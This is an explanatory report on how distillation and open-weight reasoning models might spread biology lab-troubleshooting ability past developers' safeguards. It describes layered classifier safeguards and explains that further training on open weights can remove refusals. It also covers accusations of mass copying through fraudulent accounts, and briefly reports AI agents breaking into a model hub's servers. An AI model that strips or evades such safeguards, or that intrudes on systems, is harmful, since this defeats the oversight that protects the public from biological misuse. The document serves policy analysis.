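# How distillation and open-weight reasoning models spread biology troubleshooting ability

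## Reasoning models, open weights and laboratory troubleshooting

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage one word or piece of a word at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Over the past two years, such models have become good at working out why a biology experiment failed and what to change. Every working biologist needs this skill, including those developing vaccines and drugs. It would also help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so several of the companies with the most capable models now restrict what their products will explain about biology. Those restrictions cover the companies' own services, but other developers publish models that anyone may download.

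The written steps can affect the answer because everything a model has written so far becomes part of the input for its next word. A reasoning model can therefore write down a guess, check it against the facts in the question, drop it and try another. Developers usually teach models to do this by giving them many problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the patterns of written reasoning that led to correct ones. A trace does not always accurately show how the model reached its answer, but it is ordinary text, so anyone who obtains it can train another model on it.

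### Why experiments fail

Baking bread offers a harmless example of troubleshooting. Suppose a baker follows a recipe and the loaf comes out flat and dense. The yeast may have been dead, the kitchen too cold, or the rising time too short. Each cause leaves different signs. Dead yeast will not foam in warm sugared water, while cold dough would have risen if the baker had waited. The baker lists the possible causes, looks for an observation that tells them apart, does the easiest test first and changes one thing at a time. A model that writes out its steps is well suited to this process because it consists of a series of small inferences.

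Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. For example, a recipe may say to knead dough "until smooth and elastic", but this means little to someone who has never felt dough at that stage.

Pipetting is the transfer of small volumes of liquid with a precise dropper. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reports that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get it right. A written procedure may call for gentle pipetting, but how gentle depends on the molecule, the volume and the thickness of the liquid. A novice can ruin a sample without learning why. One reader who had worked with DNA replied that the essay exaggerates, and that basic coordination and a little instruction are enough for most solutions.

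Many biosecurity researchers think failed experiments stop beginners more than missing facts do. Olvera points out that written procedures for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, consulted specialists for *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and concluded that the processes behind biological weapons demand knowledge and skill, often fail, and frequently contain a bottleneck step. A model would therefore help mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period, and much less by leaking a single fact. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* names three technical barriers that make an attack by a lone individual very unlikely at present. One is the need for specialised laboratory skill, a barrier that a future AI "lab coach" might lower by supplying detailed procedures and troubleshooting.

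Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risk, gives information more weight. He told Transformer, for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that getting all the relevant information in one synthesised answer is a stark change from searching for it piece by piece and probably failing to find it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that AI advice can replace experience. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a user without basic skills cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one, and that even flawless instructions must be adapted to local water, reagents and equipment. As evidence, she cites a Soviet production plant that had extensive written procedures and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, but still needed five years to produce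 it. The plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to work beside them. She adds that some tacit knowledge belongs to teams and is lost when they break up.

Much of this dispute is about how much of a skilled person's knowledge can be put into words. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tests its models on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the tacit-knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and the troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers that only people who have tried the procedure would know. These questions test know-how that someone has managed to write down, which Ouagrham-Gormley argues is a narrow part of the whole. A model cannot do the manual work of an experiment, but it can suggest what to check when one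 fails. Fixing a failed experiment takes both hands-on skill and advice, and nobody has settled how much of each is needed.

Researchers distinguish between what a model can answer and how much it helps the person using it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with only their other tools, usually a search engine and published papers. Suppose that 50 of 100 beginners bake a good loaf with a cookbook and the internet, and that 60 of another 100 do so with a model as well. The uplift is ten percentage points, regardless of how good the model's answers were. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes uplift as a widely recognised way AI could cause harm in biology, and also as a way it could benefit science, since a model may help pass on the tacit knowledge that experiments depend on.

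OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity about this, each of whom spent three to five hours with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests. They expected the model to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience and judgment. Inexperienced users would still need practical skill, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. These opinions do not measure uplift, but they suggest that complete beginners are not the people best placed to use such advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised by Inside Privacy, also finds that general-purpose models can help troubleshoot laboratory procedures, but that their effect on real-world risk remains substantially uncertain.

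### Who controls a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The developer or a licensed host | Anyone with suitable hardware |
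| Who can watch its use | The developer or host | Whoever runs that copy |
| Who can alter its weights | The developer | Anyone with a copy |
| Who can withdraw it | The developer, from one user or from all | Nobody, once others hold copies |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may also monitor its traffic. Users who dislike the monitoring can switch to another host or run the model on their own hardware.

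In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and the company said it could not assert that they intended harm, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned their accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer could not have inspected their conversations or cut off their access.

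Open-weight models tend to cost less than closed ones, and users can adapt them to specialised jobs. They can also help when a closed model's safeguards interfere with legitimate work. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing models. Safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack, so the company turned to open-weight models.

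### Safeguards inside and around a model

Model-level safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, are trained into the weights. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen text, monitoring, and account bans, are added around a hosted model.

ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, had both at its release in July 2025. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable advice on dual-use biology, meaning work that can be used for medicine or for harm. It also added two automated checks outside the model. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology and passes it to a separate reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the response. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for accounts to ban.

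OpenAI tested the training without the outer checks, using prompts that biologists with doctorates had written to extract forbidden material. Training alone produced a safe response about 88 per cent of the time, and the outer checks had to handle the rest.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the release includes the model-level safeguards but not the system-level ones. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which can weaken or remove its tendency to refuse. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that for open-weight models such safeguards are "effectively meaningless". His assessment applies to people determined to get past the safeguards, since refusals still turn away casual users who haven't changed the model.

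### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy requires these protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had examined before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 met the ASL-3 threshold, but could no longer rule out that the model needed the protections. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, stayed under the lighter ASL-2 standard.

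ASL-3 combines deployment and security measures. During deployment, classifiers scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, initially only material related to biological weapons. Slower monitoring afterwards helps catch what the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report ways around the classifiers, and vetted organisations can obtain exemptions for legitimate research. To make the weights harder to steal, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to authorise certain actions. The deployment measures depend on this security, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers or account bans.

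In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach High capability, its threshold for a model that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It also said that laboratory troubleshooting guidance and detailed step-by-step instructions can be risky in the wrong hands. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent as High, its first product classified that way for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, but its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, the new one was somewhat better, and the company judged that such small improvements could add up to crossing it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives the same precautionary reason for treating the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as High.

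Other companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests also could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. These developers were no longer confident that their models were too weak to matter, but no company had demonstrated that a novice could succeed with one.

### From the frontier to the laboratory

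A company's safeguards protect only against misuse of its own models. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in June 2025, warning that not all organisations would take the same precautions and that the world might soon face widely accessible AI ability in biology. Five things have to happen before a protected ability can help someone outside those protections. Each needs its own evidence because, for example, a high score on troubleshooting questions shows what a model can write, but not what a beginner can do with it.

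1. The ability appears at the frontier, that is, in the most capable models that exist at a given date.
2. Another developer copies or matches it. The main method of copying is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), often including its reasoning traces. A developer can also match the ability independently, with its own data and computing power. The time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it is the lag, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in general.
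3. A developer releases the weights. Distillation alone does not bring this about, since a company can keep a distilled model closed.
4. The released model loses its safeguards. The system-level ones never left the original developer's servers, and someone with the weights may train away the rest.
5. The model helps, or fails to help, a person in a laboratory. That person has to notice that something went wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, tell good advice from bad and carry it out by hand, with equipment and materials that may be hard to obtain.

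## How reasoning is copied from a large model into a small one

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. A large model needs expensive hardware for every answer, so a developer may use it as a teacher to train a smaller student model. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the main approach today is to train small students on long traces from strong reasoning models. The student has its own weights, so anyone who has them can run it without the teacher.

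### From question to trained student

The developer begins with a large set of questions whose answers it knows. For example, how much do twelve pens cost if they come in packs of three for £2? The teacher answers the question several times and writes out its steps each time. In one attempt it works out that twelve pens make four packs, multiplies four by £2 and gets £8. In another it multiplies twelve by £2 and gets £24. A program compares both results with the known answer, keeps the trace that ends in £8 and discards the other.

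This check covers only the final answer, so a trace with bad steps can pass if its answer happens to be correct. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, cites a medical model that was right 95 per cent of the time although 68 per cent of its logic was clinically incorrect.

The developer then trains the student on the traces that remain. The student receives the question and the trace up to some point, and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. The number that training tries to reduce is the loss. For one trace it is:

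$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer in order, and $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. The student's weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. Suppose the next token is "four". If the student gives it a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. If the probability rises to 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

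During training, the student always continues the teacher's text. In use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes it has already made.

### Matching the teacher's full probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. It describes training a student model to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer, not only the teacher's final choice. For example, an image classifier that correctly recognises a BMW also gives tiny probabilities to wrong answers, and "garbage truck" gets a much larger one than "carrot". Those small probabilities are useful for training because they contain information about which things resemble each other.

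A network turns its raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer into a probability $q_i$ with this formula:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If two answers have scores of 4 and 1, the first is about 20 times as likely at a temperature of 1, but less than three times as likely at a temperature of 3. A higher temperature therefore makes the teacher's small probabilities large enough for the student to learn from.

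Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training set. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried information about what a 3 looks like.

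For a language model, the equivalent loss compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary:

$$L_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula, $v$ runs over all possible tokens and $q$ is the teacher's probability for each. If $q$ is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token, the formula becomes the loss for written traces.

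*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) divides current methods for distilling reasoning into those that use the teacher's raw scores and those that use its traces. Raw scores hold more information per token, but the developer needs access to them, and comparing them token by token is simplest when the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. A trace is plain text, which a developer can store, publish and use to train almost any student.

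### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. All seven were open-weight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company made them. R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training, on problems with checkable answers. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several reasoning traces for each question in a large set. DeepSeek kept the correct ones and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

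This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added roughly 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. Mathematics made up 49 per cent of the set, programming 26 per cent, and science and related technical subjects 1.3 per cent.

The students started as existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. They had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights, while R1 has 671 billion. DeepSeek trained each student on the full set of examples two or three times and did no reinforcement learning afterwards.

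The table gives their scores in per cent. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming contest problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, so guessing earns about 25 per cent. GPT-4o was a leading closed model of 2024 that did not write a long reasoning trace before answering.

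| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
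| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

On every test, the 32-billion-parameter student came within about ten points of its teacher, a model about twenty times its size. Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o in mathematics, but it scored far below GPT-4o in science.

DeepSeek also checked whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It ran reinforcement learning directly on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored about 26, 7 and 17 points higher.

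One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen a good solution only after the model has found it, and a weak model seldom solves a hard problem. A student trained on traces is given the solution. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME results, because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A different 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics did improve, so the method can work at this size. The 32-billion-parameter comparison also tested only one starting model and one training recipe.

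The comparison leaves out the work of building the teacher, and distillation is possible only once someone has built a good one. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But R1's release gave anyone trying to catch up a tested method and a teacher they could run themselves.

### How few traces are enough

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, but a student can improve greatly with far fewer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues used only 1,000 in *s1* (2025). They began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a trace for each from one of Google's Gemini models. After discarding badly formatted examples, they removed every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

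Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The researchers could also make the finished model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its trace whenever it was about to stop. This often led it to check its work and correct a mistake.

The next table sets their results beside DeepSeek's for models that all started from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

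| Training | Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0 | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with "Wait" added | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| R1 distillation | About 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

Small differences in the table mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, and the two teams ran their tests differently. The starting models also differed, since Muennighoff and colleagues used a version that could already follow instructions, while DeepSeek used the base version. Still, training on a thousand traces closed roughly half of the gap between the student's starting score on AIME and the score of DeepSeek's student.

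The choice of examples mattered. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 at random, or only for length or variety, AIME scores fell by about 30 per cent on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the curated 1,000.

Correct answers mattered less than one might expect from DeepSeek's procedure. The researchers graded only 53.6 per cent of the traces in the final set as having the right answer. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

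If a student can improve this much from 1,000 examples, nearly half of them wrong, it probably isn't learning much new mathematics from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. On this view, the student was trained on a vast amount of mathematics before distillation, and the traces mostly get it to apply that mathematics carefully, step by step.

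Larger sets of examples do bring some improvement, as the last row of the table suggests. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) lists later sets of 220,000, 1.4 million and 3.2 million examples. Models trained on the set of 1.4 million beat DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student model on every mathematics test, and the model trained on the set of 3.2 million won a prize in an AI mathematics competition.

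### Small reasoning models in 2026

By 2026 many researchers were adapting traces to what a small student can absorb. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* notes that models below about 10 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and may learn more from shorter, simpler traces. The smallest models may not have enough capacity. In *Stratos* (2025), students with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters missed the target accuracy in mathematics even after distillation. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did better, but it trained on many more examples and started from a model already specialised in mathematics.

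Other developers build reasoning models for a single field, such as finance, astronomy or farming. In June 2026 Ferdinan and colleagues described a growing number of these models, which often beat much larger general ones in the studies the researchers surveyed. One reason the researchers give is that a general model uses much of its capacity for casual conversation, many languages and other material that a specialised model doesn't need.

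### What the traces cost

As an illustration, suppose a developer wants 800,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each, and the teacher costs $2 per million tokens.

- 800,000 traces × 5,000 tokens = 4 billion tokens
- 4,000 million tokens × $2 per million = $8,000

DeepSeek's actual figure was close to this. Creating its set of examples took about 5,000 hours of chip time, or $10,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed in *DeepSeek-R1*.

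The $8,000 pays only for the traces that the developer keeps. If three out of four attempts fail the check, the bill rises to $32,000. The developer also has to collect questions with known answers, train the student and pay for experiments that don't work. Training on a small set is cheap. The s1 run used about seven hours of chip time, or about $14 at the same hourly price.

The largest omission by far is the student's pretraining, in which it learned language, mathematics and much science from an enormous body of text before distillation. DeepSeek did not publish what this cost Alibaba or Meta, but its own base model gives a sense of the scale, having learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, 3,700 times the 4 billion in the example. A student's developer can skip this expense only because another company has already paid it and released the weights.

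The sum also leaves out the cost of training the teacher. DeepSeek puts the cost of reinforcement learning for R1 and the earlier version it built on at about $284,000, not counting the base model. Anyone who distils R1 pays none of that. An individual or a small group could therefore afford distillation as long as other developers keep releasing capable base models and making good traces available.

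### Reasoning habits and stored facts

A student might learn both reasoning habits and the facts its teacher uses from the teacher's traces. The habits include breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake. Each habit appears in nearly every trace, whereas a particular fact may appear in one or in none.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that reasoning habits carry over from teacher to student. The study examined which sentences in a reasoning trace a model relies on most when it writes the rest. Many of these sentences plan the next step or express doubt about the last one. After distillation, a student with 3 billion parameters ranked the sentences in its teacher's mathematics traces more as the teacher did, with the correlation rising from 0.70 to 0.78. The change was modest because the two models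 already largely agreed. The teacher was itself one of DeepSeek's distilled students, so the experiment also shows that reasoning can pass through a second round of copying.

A small model can copy a large model's reasoning habits without giving better answers. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explored and checked more than the models they started from, but also overthought more, and the share of their attempts that succeeded often fell. The extra exploration helped in the Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. On ordinary competition problems, the distilled model could do worse than before distillation.

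*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. The title refers to a Chinese story about a man who tries to copy how people in the city of Handan walk and forgets how to walk himself. After distillation, models needed about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer, and their average correlation with human patterns of thinking fell from 0.53 to 0.34. The study concludes that students treat long reasoning as a style to imitate. That may be part of what happens, but style alone can't easily explain why the s1 student's AIME score nearly doubled.

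Facts seem to carry over less well. The s1 experiment is the cleanest comparison because the researchers tested the same model before and after training. Without the added "Wait", distillation removed about a third of the model's errors on AIME and more than half on MATH-500, but only 15 per cent on GPQA's science questions. Similarly, the distilled version of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the other version by much more in mathematics and programming than in science.

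The contrast is clearest in the smallest students. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but on GPQA it scored 33.8, not far above guessing, while GPT-4o scored 49.9. A model that small has less room to store facts, and reasoning can't supply a fact it never learned, such as a boiling point. Some of the imbalance arises because DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from versions of Qwen built for mathematics.

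The comparison between students and their teacher is less clear. The 7-billion-parameter student reached about 70 per cent of R1's score on both AIME and GPQA. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn on GPQA from both models' scores reduces the student's share to about half. Some of that half will reflect knowledge the student had before distillation. DeepSeek's table of students does not include their scores from before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) criticises other distillation studies for the same omission.

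Another explanation for the weaker results in science is that the traces contained so little of it. Small students might gain more if developers gave them more scientific examples. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), which used problems from a school mathematics competition, the student improved substantially in algebra and number theory, which were common in its training set, but remained weak in geometry, which was less common. The gap between mathematics and science could partly reflect a similar imbalance in what developers chose to include.

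Larger scientific sets are harder to build because someone has to supply questions with answers that a program can check. In their survey, Ferdinan and colleagues scored each discipline from 0 to 3 according to how many published studies offered new methods and training data for reasoning models. The life sciences averaged 2.17, compared with 2.36 for the physical sciences and engineering. When they counted only publicly available resources, the averages fell to 1.89 and 1.95. These averages cover very different kinds of work, and Ferdinan and colleagues warn that laboratory-based fields have few ready-made resources.

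### Looking facts up

Longer reasoning is a poor substitute for missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's distilled models, on questions that depend on facts, and found that having them reason for longer was not yet effective. A search tool could help more, because the model could look up facts it had not stored.

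*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, that suggest how much copying reasoning into a small model might achieve. On the AIME math exam, o1-mini scored 63.6 and GPT-4o scored 9.3. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, o1-mini scored 7.0 to GPT-4o's 38.2. But on FRAMES, which tests reasoning over long documents, o1-mini's 76.9 was close to GPT-4o's 80.5. A small model can apparently reason well with facts it doesn't remember if it is given the right text.

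This is only indirect evidence about search. The tests use different questions, and working with supplied documents is easier than finding them. R1 could not use a search engine when DeepSeek released it. DeepSeek expected web access to raise R1's GPQA score substantially, but did not report testing this. Search also cannot supply tacit knowledge that nobody has written down.

None of these results directly measures whether small student models can troubleshoot biology experiments. DeepSeek reported its students' results on five tests and Muennighoff and colleagues on three, but none of the tests involves laboratory procedures. GPQA comes closest, though it also covers chemistry and physics and is multiple choice, with four options per question. Its scores are still a better guide than mathematics scores, because a student that has learned to consider the possible causes of a failed experiment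 one by one still has to know, or look up, the sign each cause leaves.

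## Copying closed models through their public services

DeepSeek distilled its own teacher model into smaller ones. A developer without a strong teacher can instead collect answers from another company's closed model. Any user who saves enough questions and answers can build a training set this way without the model's weights, which stay on the company's servers.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo language models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers cannot use Hinton's original method on a closed model because the services do not give them the probabilities it needs. They can train only on the text the model returns, so it matters a great deal whether that text includes the reasoning trace. A student model trained only on the answer "£8" does not learn to divide twelve pens into packs of three. In a later article, *How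 distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that answers without their traces would be very hard to train on.

Developers therefore hide their models' reasoning traces or show only a summary. OpenAI does not show the traces by default. Google showed Gemini's for a time and then hid them, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation. Another developer can still use a closed model to grade a student model's attempts, write new practice problems or clean up existing data, because these uses require only ordinary answers.

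### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude over 16 million requests and collect its responses. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the campaigns also broke its terms of service.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
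|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step jobs, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step jobs |

The list does not include biology. Anthropic gave bioweapons as one reason to worry about copied models, but did not claim that any of the three companies had tried to get answers about biology.

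Anthropic made the attribution itself and expressed high confidence in it, citing network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also has an interest in the attribution, since it competes with these companies and supports American limits on chip exports to China. It argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those limits.

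Anthropic's next public figures were much larger. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named seven Chinese developers and gave volumes for five.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
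| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | No figure | |

The accusation against Alibaba was already public in June. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reported on a letter in which Anthropic told senators and White House officials of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures cannot be added. In September, Anthropic said that Alibaba had collected reasoning traces from two Claude Opus models, mainly on software engineering and long multi-step tasks, and had used them to help train three generations of Qwen. Other developers build on Qwen, as DeepSeek and Muennighoff et al. did with earlier versions, so anything Alibaba copied could spread to other models.

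The figures for exchanges are best read as a measure of traffic, because not every exchange becomes a training example for a student model. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and collected exchanges for training. It also says Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up traces it had already obtained.

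Zhipu also tried to copy skills in cybersecurity, the only dangerous field that Anthropic names as a target. Neither of Anthropic's accounts describes a distillation campaign aimed at biology.

### Other accusers, and the replies

In 2025, after the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI and Google also reported attacks in February 2026, and Google cited one of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported.

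Outsiders have sometimes inferred from a model itself that it was copied from others. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when asked, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*.

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had no comment in June. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

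China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the American agencies by calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The state newspaper Global Times carried the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* and added that the advisory contained no evidence. In June, Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, had told the same newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused three months later.

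The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic openly distils its own models. But this does not show whether these companies used fake accounts, and so far the public has only Anthropic's description of the evidence.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic argued in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. In September it said outright that Claude's safeguards do not transfer, but it published no measurements with either statement.

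For system-level safeguards, none are needed, because these stay on Anthropic's servers. A company that hosts the student has to build its own.

Refusals are less predictable because a student can learn them like any other text. If a teacher refuses 50 out of 1,000 questions and a developer trains a student on all 1,000 responses, the student becomes more likely to refuse similar questions. But a developer who wants coding skill will mostly ask coding questions, which the teacher seldom refuses, and will probably discard any response that doesn't contain a solution, so the student sees almost no refusals. Any tendency to refuse must then come from the student's earlier training, whose effects distillation may weaken, or from safety training that the developer adds afterwards.

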